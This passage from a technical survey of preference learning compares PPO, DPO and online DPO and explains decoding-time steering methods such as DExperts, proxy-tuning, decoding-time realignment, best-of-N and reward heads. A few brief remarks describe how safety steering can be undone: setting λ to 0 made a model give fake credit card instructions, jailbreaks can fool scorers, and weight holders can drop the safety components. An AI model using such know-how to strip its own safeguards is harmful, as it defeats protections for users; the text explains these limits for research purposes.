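Xu and colleagues also compared the methods experimentally on dialogue, safety and competitive programming. They included iterative DPO, which repeats DPO in rounds. In each round, the latest policy generates new responses, a reward model or a set of program tests labels them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. The dialogue and safety rows below are for Llama 2 7B, and the programming rows are for Code Llama 34B.

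| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness in the safety test | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems | 3.9% | Not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

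The APPS figures are the share of problems for which at least one of five programs was correct. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that passed the public tests.

PPO's lead over DPO was modest in dialogue, where it won 42% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, lost 30% and tied the rest. Its lead was large in programming. On CodeContests, DPO trained the model on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and after one pass the model wrote meaningless fragments. This looks like catastrophic displacement, although Xu and colleagues did not measure which responses gained probability. Errors in a reward model cannot explain the programming results, because the labels came from running the programs. Iterative DPO had a different disadvantage on APPS, where some of its pairs were partly off-policy because it used a solution from the dataset as the preferred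 response when none of the model's five attempts was correct.

The safety experiments show how much DPO depends on its data. A model trained with general SFT and then DPO gave safe responses 55.4% of the time. Adding SFT on safe responses from the preference data raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs with two unsafe responses raised it to 80.8%. Also removing pairs with two safe responses raised it to 95.8%, but the helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86. One possible explanation for the gains comes from Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, in which pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers caused the most displacement.

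PPO depends just as much on its settings. With batches of 64, a basic version solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, compared with 38.6% for the SFT model. Normalising the advantages across each batch raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy to 44.4%. A study that used the basic version would have found PPO worse than iterative DPO. Even with all the improvements, PPO scored slightly below SFT on APPS with the seven-billion-parameter model (29.4% against 30.0%). Some of the disagreement between studies of PPO and DPO probably comes from how well each group tuned PPO.

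### Is it the algorithm or the data?

Comparisons of PPO and DPO change both the loss and the source of the responses. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) kept the loss fixed by using DPO's throughout. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, and a reward model from the same SFT checkpoint and the same preferences. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and they paired the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest.

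Online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the gap was about the same for different amounts of preference data. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

This is puzzling, because the reward model's labels add no information about people's preferences to the original data. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's log-probabilities, RLHF and offline training have the same solution, provided that optimisation is perfect and the policy class contains that solution. This holds even when coverage is poor. The result is consistent with that of Song and colleagues, whose reward model has bounded scores and so cannot represent everything that log-probabilities can.

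Both versions used the same regularisation and number of training steps, so neither factor can explain the gap. Nearly tripling the online dataset with new prompts barely changed the win rate, though it should have helped if the gap arose because extra samples made optimisation easier.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that scoring a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model only has to score a finished text, while a policy's logits have to act as a Q-function, which predicts at each token how the rest of the text will turn out. With limited data, the reward model learns more accurately, and reinforcement learning then uses its scores to train a policy. Their reward model ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. A much smaller reward model was also about as good at picking the best of several summaries, as expected if scoring is the easier task.

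They then tested two cases where the advantage should disappear. In the first, the summaries had only two words, so there was little to plan, and online DPO improved the win rate by about one point. In the second, the reward was the overlap with a human-written summary. Scoring a summary this way requires knowing the human-written one, and anyone who knows it can simply write it. Online DPO did not improve results there, although further offline training still did. Both results fit the prediction, but short summaries differ from long ones in other ways too, and all the evidence comes from summarisation.

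Other researchers give more weight to the samples. Song and colleagues report that Tang and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline methods, tested several other explanations for the advantage of online training, and attributed it to on-policy sampling. Song and colleagues also report that Tajwar and colleagues (2024) found that on-policy sampling and losses that lower the likelihood of bad responses each contribute, and that combining them worked best. These researchers all favour online training but disagree about why it works.

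With 25 responses per prompt, one round of online DPO on 10,000 prompts requires generating and scoring 250,000 responses. People could not label that many in each round, so online DPO usually needs a reward model, one of the parts that DPO was meant to remove. It still needs no value model, and with a few large rounds the developer can generate responses and train the model at separate times.

### What developers do now

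Recent open models tend to combine the methods. The developers of OLMo 2 used SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives average scores on ten tests after the first two stages.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 36.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B | 51.4 | 55.9 |
| 13B | 56.6 | 62.0 |
| 32B | 61.7 | 68.8 |

The gain from DPO grew with model size, although a single test supplied more than a third of the 32B model's gain.

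*Olmo 3* (2025) keeps the same order and tests whether the DPO stage helps. Training the SFT model further on only the preferred responses from the preference data worsened every test score, while DPO on the full pairs improved the model. The preferred responses were evidently no better than what the model could already learn to write, but they were better than the dispreferred ones, and DPO could use that difference. *Olmo 3* calls this delta learning. A developer therefore needs two sources of responses of clearly different quality, but neither has to be better than the model itself.

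The developers then ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on two versions of the seven-billion-parameter model, one with a DPO stage and one with only SFT. They selected problems of suitable difficulty for each version. The DPO version did better overall. On a few tests that RLVR targets directly, such as the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the SFT version nearly matched the DPO version but never overtook it. For this model, 1,000 steps of RLVR did not make up for the missing DPO stage, though a much longer run might have closed the gap.

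Developers sometimes return to an earlier stage of training. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model that was trained on another model's outputs, then with DPO, two rounds of reinforcement learning, more SFT, and a third round of reinforcement learning. Its developers returned to SFT because the second round brought little improvement and became unstable. In the first round of reinforcement learning, they updated the policy that generated responses only once every 19 training steps on average, so many of the responses used in this "online" training came from a slightly outdated policy.

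Not every developer includes a DPO stage. Swamy and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 as reasoning models whose developers relied on on-policy reinforcement learning. Such training suits problems whose answers a program can check, because the program needs no preference data and is harder to exploit than a reward model. The program does not directly measure tone or which of two correct explanations is clearer, so preference data remain useful for those qualities.

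Much less is known about closed models, because their developers generally don't publish full training recipes or scores after each stage. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT and Claude were trained using PPO with a reward model, but outsiders cannot tell how much of a current closed model's behaviour comes from a direct preference loss, or whether its developers used one at all.

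## Changing or selecting outputs at generation time

Developers can also intervene while a model generates text, without changing its weights. They can change the logits before the software picks each token, or generate several responses and keep the best one. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song et al., 2024) lists such "training-free" methods as one of four types of preference learning algorithm. Most of these methods rely on another trained model, so "training-free" applies only to the main model.

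### Adding the difference between two models' logits

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steer a language model with two others. They fine-tune one, the expert, on text with a desirable quality, and the other, the anti-expert, on text with the opposite quality. At each step all three models read the text so far, and the next token is sampled using the logits

z_new = z + α ( z⁺ − z⁻ )

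Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the strength of the change. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that the main model gives tokens A, B and C the logits 2, 1 and 0, and that the expert's logits minus the anti-expert's are −1, 1 and 0. If α is 1, the new logits are 1, 2 and 0, so A and B swap probabilities.

| Token | Main model's logit | Expert minus anti-expert | Probability, α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
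|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 0.665 | 0.450 | 0.245 | 0.045 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.450 | 0.665 | 0.909 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.045 |

The anti-expert cancels what the two fine-tuned models have in common. For example, an expert trained on polite online comments and an anti-expert trained on rude ones both learn to write like online commenters, so subtracting the anti-expert's predictions from the expert's cancels that shared style. Contrastive weight steering uses the same idea when it subtracts one fine-tuned copy's weights from another's.

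A large difference in logits could make an absurd token likely. To prevent this, DExperts first keeps only the main model's most probable tokens, in this case the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. In the example, A and B together have 91%, so DExperts would remove C before the experts have any effect.

Liu, Sap and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments, then used these models to steer GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) with an α of 2. GPT-2 Large wrote 25 short continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and an automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. They computed the perplexities with a larger GPT-2 model.

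| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| Further pretraining on non-toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| DExperts with only an anti-expert | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, 124-million-parameter experts | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| DExperts, 774-million-parameter experts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

Most of the reduction in toxicity came from the contrast between the two models, since the expert by itself barely reduced it. Small experts reduced toxicity as much as large ones, but the resulting text was somewhat less fluent. Experts trained on only about 650 comments, for three minutes on one GPU, still reduced toxicity substantially. Toxicity classifiers make mistakes, so Liu, Sap and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare continuations of 120 prompts. They picked the DExperts continuation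 as less toxic more often than GPT-2's, and judged the two equally fluent.

Generating a continuation took 2 to 3.5 times as long as with GPT-2 Large alone, depending on the size of the experts. The method needs the main model's logits but not its weights, so Liu, Sap and colleagues could also apply it to the smallest GPT-3 model through OpenAI's interface, which returned log-probabilities for only the top 100 tokens. The share of prompts for which that model produced a toxic continuation fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

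### Transferring a small model's tuning to a large one

The expert can be an ordinary chat model and the anti-expert the base model it was tuned from. The difference in their logits represents what tuning changed, and adding it to a larger base model's logits approximates the result of tuning that model. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) call this proxy-tuning. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, they added the difference between the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B to the logits of the 13B and 70B base models, with an α of 1.

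| Test | 7B chat model | 70B base model | 70B, proxy-tuned | 70B chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| GSM8K, correct answers | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| ToxiGen, toxic responses | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9% | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

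Liu, Han and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the 70B base and chat models on average. This figure makes the method look stronger than it is, because the 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the same gap. On GSM8K, where the larger model's ability matters most, proxy-tuning closed only about half of the gap, but it beat direct tuning on open-ended TruthfulQA questions, which invite common misconceptions. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that changing the weights can damage knowledge that proxy-tuning leaves intact.

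The benefit of the larger base model also depends on what the small model has learned. When the expert was a 7B model specialised in Python, the proxy-tuned 70B model solved 70.7% of the problems in one programming test and 50.6% in another. The 7B expert alone scored 68.9% and 53.6%, and a directly tuned 70B model scored 89.2% and 67.6%.

One alternative to proxy-tuning is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains the large model with fewer resources by freezing its original weights and training small matrices added to each layer. After training on examples from GSM8K, the 70B model scored 63.0% with LoRA and 53.9% with proxy-tuning, while the 13B model scored 32.4% with LoRA and 43.9% with proxy-tuning. Training the 70B model with LoRA took about 15 times as long as fully fine-tuning the 7B expert, so proxy-tuning saves the most training time when the main model is large.

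#### What the added logits change

In the instruction-tuning experiments, proxy-tuning changed the 13B model's most probable token at only 14–25% of positions, depending on the test. On GSM8K, it raised the probability of the chosen token by 0.131 on average on the left side of equations, where the model sets up a calculation, and by 0.056 on the right, where only one result is correct. On TruthfulQA, it mostly raised the probability of words used to correct a false assumption or decline a request. These results suggest that proxy-tuning affects reasoning steps and style more than factual content.

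The changes were most frequent at the start of a response, which resembles Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. A good opening can be enough to produce a refusal, but it isn't always enough for a useful answer. When Liu, Han and colleagues stopped making changes after the first few tokens, the base model tended to repeat itself endlessly, so they could not save much computation this way.

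#### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, had already derived the same formula from the theory behind DPO. They take the small tuned model's implicit reward, with its base model as the reference model and a beta of 1. Using this reward with a large base model gives

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_large(y | x) · π_small,tuned(y | x) / π_small,base(y | x)

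where ∝ means "proportional to". Mitchell and colleagues apply the formula to one token at a time, which amounts to adding the logits as in proxy-tuning.

Mitchell and colleagues used this method to study what models learn at each stage of training, with models from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families. Replacing a small tuned model with a large tuned one improved factual accuracy, and combining a large base model with small-scale tuning gave nearly 70% of that improvement. Combining a small base model with large-scale tuning mainly improved helpfulness. This supports the common view that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining. However, GPT-4 judged the responses, and it agreed with crowdworkers only 61% of the time on whether a response contained a factual error. The researchers checked 30 of the disagreements and found GPT-4 right in 77% of them.

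Because the reward is a separate term, developers can also mix several rewards when they generate text. Mitchell and colleagues used DPO to train one 7B model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then took a weighted average of their rewards. The two aims conflict on a question such as how to steal a neighbour's guitars, and the weight determines which one matters more. Varying the weight gave a smooth trade-off without retraining, and using the 70B base model improved both qualities at once.

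#### Cost, vocabulary and access

Generating each token requires one pass through the large model and one through each of the two small models. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, two 7B models add 20% to the computation for a 70B model and more than double it for a 13B model. Liu, Han and colleagues measured larger slowdowns, about 1.5 times at 70B and 2.4 times at 13B, because they ran the three models one after another. A trial version that ran them in parallel on three GPUs was about as fast as an ordinary tuned model.

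Speculative decoding can reduce the delay further. The small tuned model writes a block of tokens, and the two base models each check the block in one pass. Generation resumes from the first token on which the small tuned model and the full combination disagree. When Mitchell and colleagues tested this on one set of questions, generation sped up from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the text. The 70B chat model generated 9.3 tokens per second.

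Adding logits makes sense only if the models share a vocabulary, so that each logit is matched with the logit for the same token in the other models. This usually means choosing models from one family. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids this requirement by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, a unit that all text shares. This allowed a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model and its base version to steer the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The combination consistently did better than either the Llama model or the small chat model alone.

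Access to logits is a harder limit, because the company that runs a closed model decides how much to reveal. Liu, Han and colleagues tried to update GPT-3.5's knowledge of recent news through an interface that returned log-probabilities for only five tokens and could not continue a partial response. They could therefore test only multiple-choice questions, on which accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The gain was small even though the expert had trained on articles found by searching for the test questions.

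### Changing the strength of alignment after training

A developer normally has to choose beta before preference training and retrain the model to try another value. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, avoid the retraining by mixing the logits of the aligned model with those of its reference model:

z_new = λ z_aligned + (1 − λ) z_ref

A λ of 0 gives the reference model and a λ of 1 gives the aligned one. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the alignment, and values above 1 strengthen it.

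The formula follows from the best policy in the derivation of DPO, where replacing β with β/λ raises the factor exp(r/β) to the power λ. In that derivation's example, the three responses have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the best policy for β = 1 gives them probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. Squaring the ratio of each response's best-policy probability to its reference probability (λ = 2), multiplying by the reference probability and rescaling gives 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801, which is the best policy for β = 0.5.

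The result is exact for whole responses but only approximate when the software mixes logits token by token. Suppose the reference model writes two-token responses, choosing A or B and then X or Y, with equal probability each time. The aligned model differs only after A, when it writes X with probability 0.9. With a λ of 2, the exact policy would start with A 62% of the time, because A can lead to the response with the highest reward. Mixing the logits starts with A only 50% of the time, because both models have the same probabilities for the first token. Emulated fine-tuning makes the same approximation.

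To see how much this matters, Liu, Guo and colleagues trained a summarisation model with a beta of 0.1 and used λ to imitate betas from 0.2 down to 0.01. They also retrained the model at each of these betas. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the win rates of the imitated and retrained models generally agreed, even when λ was above 1. Both sets of results showed that a beta below 0.1 would have been better. ε-DPO uses the same approximation during training to choose a beta for each pair.

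Higher values of λ eventually damage the text. Liu, Guo and colleagues asked the DPO-trained Zephyr how to make a fake credit card. The model gave instructions at λ = 0, advised against it at λ = 1 and became partly incoherent at λ = 10. In another test, a model had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding anything. It invented claims when λ was near zero and copied the list word for word at λ = 5, with the best results in between. The credit card test also shows that anyone who controls λ can switch off the alignment by setting it to 0.

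Because the two models are the same size, this method doubles the time and memory needed for generation. Mixing the models' weights would avoid this but gave worse results. Liu, Guo and colleagues therefore suggest using λ to find a promising beta and then retraining once at that value. *DeRaDiff* (2026) extends the method to models that generate images.

### Scoring unfinished responses

Another way to steer generation is to train a scorer that reads an unfinished response and predicts how good the finished one will be. FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021, trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the finished text will have a desired property, such as a formal tone. It multiplies each candidate token's probability by this estimate:

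P_new(token) ∝ P(token) · P(property | text so far + token)

Suppose the estimates for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. Multiplying them by the original probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and rescaling gives 0.356, 0.524 and 0.120. This is the same as adding the logarithm of each estimate to the token's logit. If the classifier were perfect, then by Bayes' rule the result would be exactly the main model's distribution conditional on the text having the property.

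*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) replaces the classifier with a prefix scorer, which predicts the reward the finished response will earn if the main model writes the rest. The method multiplies each candidate token's probability by the exponential of its predicted reward, after scaling that reward by a coefficient that sets the strength of control. The scorer has to rate many candidates for every token generated. This takes a lot of computation if it reads each candidate text separately, so a developer may limit it to the most likely tokens.

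GenARM, which Yuancheng Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024, reduces this computation by using a language model as the scorer. The reward of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities that this model gives its tokens, so one pass scores every possible next token. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs. At generation time, GenARM multiplies the scorer's log-probabilities by a coefficient and adds them to the main model's, so it resembles DExperts without an anti-expert. Unlike a scorer that reads plain text, it also needs the two models to share a vocabulary.

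#### Choosing block by block

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* also describes a method in which the main model writes K alternative continuations of a few tokens each, the scorer picks one, and the model continues from there. This method doesn't change the logits, so the developer only needs to be able to sample text and continue a partial response. Users can start reading once the first continuation is picked.

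*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared choosing among continuations during generation with choosing among complete 256-token responses. It used 1,024 prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and scored each response by the lowest of several rewards. Choosing among four continuations every 16 tokens scored higher than choosing the best of 16 complete responses, although the model generated only a quarter as many tokens.

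This is partly because choosing among four options for each of 16 blocks allows about four billion possible responses, whereas the other method considers only 16. However, the scorer has to judge unfinished text, and an early mistake affects every later block. The comparison measured rewards, so it does not show that people would prefer the text.

### Choosing among finished responses

The simplest method is best-of-N sampling. The model generates N responses to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This method doesn't need the model's logits, and the reward model can have a different vocabulary from the model generating the responses. The N responses can be generated at the same time, but the total computation is about N times what a single response takes.

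Best-of-N can only select from what the model already writes. If one in ten responses is good and the scorer always recognises it, the best of 16 is good 81% of the time. If one in 1,000 is good, this falls to 1.6%. More generally, the method can make any particular response at most N times as likely. If no two responses have the same score, the KL divergence between its output and the model's own is

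log N − (N − 1)/N

The divergence is 1.8 nats for 16 responses and 3.9 nats for 128, whereas Song and colleagues measured 45 nats after training a small summarisation model with DPO. The small divergence limits how far best-of-N can exploit errors in the reward model, though a larger N still raises the chance that one of the responses gets a higher score than it deserves.

#### Direct Preference Heads

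Best-of-N usually needs a separate reward model. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović instead add a small reward head to the language model itself. After the last token of a response, the head takes the final hidden state h and computes

r = f(h) · w

where w is a trained vector and f transforms the hidden state. They tried three versions of f, and the largest, a small network with 19 million parameters, worked best overall.

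They also tried two losses. The separable loss trains the score of each response towards a fixed target:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(r⁺) − ε log σ(−r⁺) − (1 − ε) log σ(−r⁻) − ε log σ(r⁻)

The contrastive loss is the conservative DPO loss with the head's scores in place of the implicit rewards, so it depends only on the difference between the scores. With an ε of 0.1, it is lowest when the preferred response scores 2.197 more than the dispreferred one, while the separable loss is lowest when the preferred response scores 2.197 and the dispreferred one scores −2.197. The separable loss did better on language understanding and reading comprehension, and the contrastive loss did better at choosing sentence continuations. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović suggest that this is because several continuations may be plausible even when only one is marked correct. They used the separable loss in their main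 experiments.

A head can work on a frozen model, but they expected the hidden states of an SFT model to be poorly suited to computing rewards. They therefore trained the head and the rest of the model together, adding the head's loss to that of conservative DPO. The DPO loss keeps the model near its starting point and makes it slightly more likely to write good candidates. Its target margin is only 1.8 nats with a beta of 0.6 and an assumed error rate of 0.25. A further penalty keeps the weights near their values after SFT.

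They tested a model with 551 million parameters on GLUE (language understanding tasks), the seven common-sense tests in the GPT4All suite, and RACE (reading comprehension questions from school exams). On each, they chose answers either by average log-probability per token or by the head's score.

| Test | SFT model, log-probability | After joint training, log-probability | After joint training, reward head |
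|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 68.2 | 72.7 | 75.0 |
| GPT4All | 53.04 | 57.05 | 60.21 |
| RACE | 53.8 | 61.6 | 62.5 |

Joint training raised the scores on all three by more than switching to the head did. About two thirds of the head's gain on GPT4All came from one test, HellaSwag, where accuracy rose from 44.8% to 59.4%. Accuracy fell from 72.4% to 68.8% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović also trained heads on four frozen Qwen1.5 models, which tests selection without changing the main model. Each cell gives the score with log-probabilities, then the score with the head.

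| Frozen model | GLUE | GPT4All | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, base | 41.9, 45.7 | 53.1, 48.5 | 51.4, 41.2 |
| 0.5B, chat | 39.8, 49.0 | 49.7, 49.7 | 50.3, 46.9 |
| 1.8B, base | 47.0, 59.2 | 62.5, 51.6 | 68.1, 46.6 |
| 1.8B, chat | 53.9, 62.4 | 61.7, 54.5 | 67.5, 53.3 |

The head raised every model's score on GLUE and lowered every model's score on RACE, where it has to judge an answer against a long passage. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović attribute the lower RACE scores to frozen hidden states that lack the necessary information. They also found that heads learn more slowly on a frozen model, so longer training might have reduced the drop.

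These tests provide little evidence of how well a head would select open-ended responses. Each question comes with a short list of answers, one of which is counted as correct. A model answering a user has to write its own candidates, which may all be wrong, or all be acceptable and differ only in clarity or tone. The head was also trained on pairs from the same benchmarks, with the correct answer marked as preferred, so the tests required the kind of choice it had been trained to make. A direct test would have the model write several responses to each new prompt and ask people whether the head had picked the best one.

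#### Detecting a harmful response

A reward head scores a response after the model has written it. The score can show that a response is harmful, but the head doesn't change the logits, so it doesn't make the model less likely to write such a response. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović acknowledge that the service provider or the user is therefore responsible for rejecting harmful responses. In the joint training, conservative DPO could make the model less likely to write them.

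If a model writes a harmful response to a prompt 30% of the time, a perfect scorer choosing among four samples would return a harmful one only when all four are harmful, which happens 0.8% of the time. If the model always writes a harmful response, the scorer can only choose the least harmful, so the provider also needs to refuse when no response reaches a minimum score. In both cases, the provider has to hold back the text until it has been scored. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safety measures, may also lead a real scorer to give a harmful response a high score.

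### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the main model | Extra computation | Same vocabulary needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, proxy-tuning, emulated fine-tuning | Logits, or log-probabilities of the top tokens | Two more models for every token | Yes, unless predictions are converted to bytes |
| Decoding-time realignment | Logits of the aligned and reference models | A second model of the same size for every token | Yes, but the two models normally share one already |
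| FUDGE and token-by-token controlled decoding | Logits | A scorer that rates the candidates for every token | No, if the scorer reads plain text |
| GenARM | Logits | One more language model for every token | Yes |
| Block-by-block selection | Ability to continue a partial response | K continuations and K scores per block | No |
| Best-of-N | Finished responses | N responses and N scores | No |
| Direct Preference Heads | Hidden states | N responses and a small head | The head is part of the model |

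These methods require extra computation for every response, whereas the computation needed for preference training does not grow with use. Selection can also supply training data, as in the sample-and-rank version of SLiC-HF and in online DPO, which moves the sampling and scoring into training. Training on this data also stores the result in the model's weights. Without such training, anyone who obtains the main model's weights can run it without the experts, the scorer or the head.
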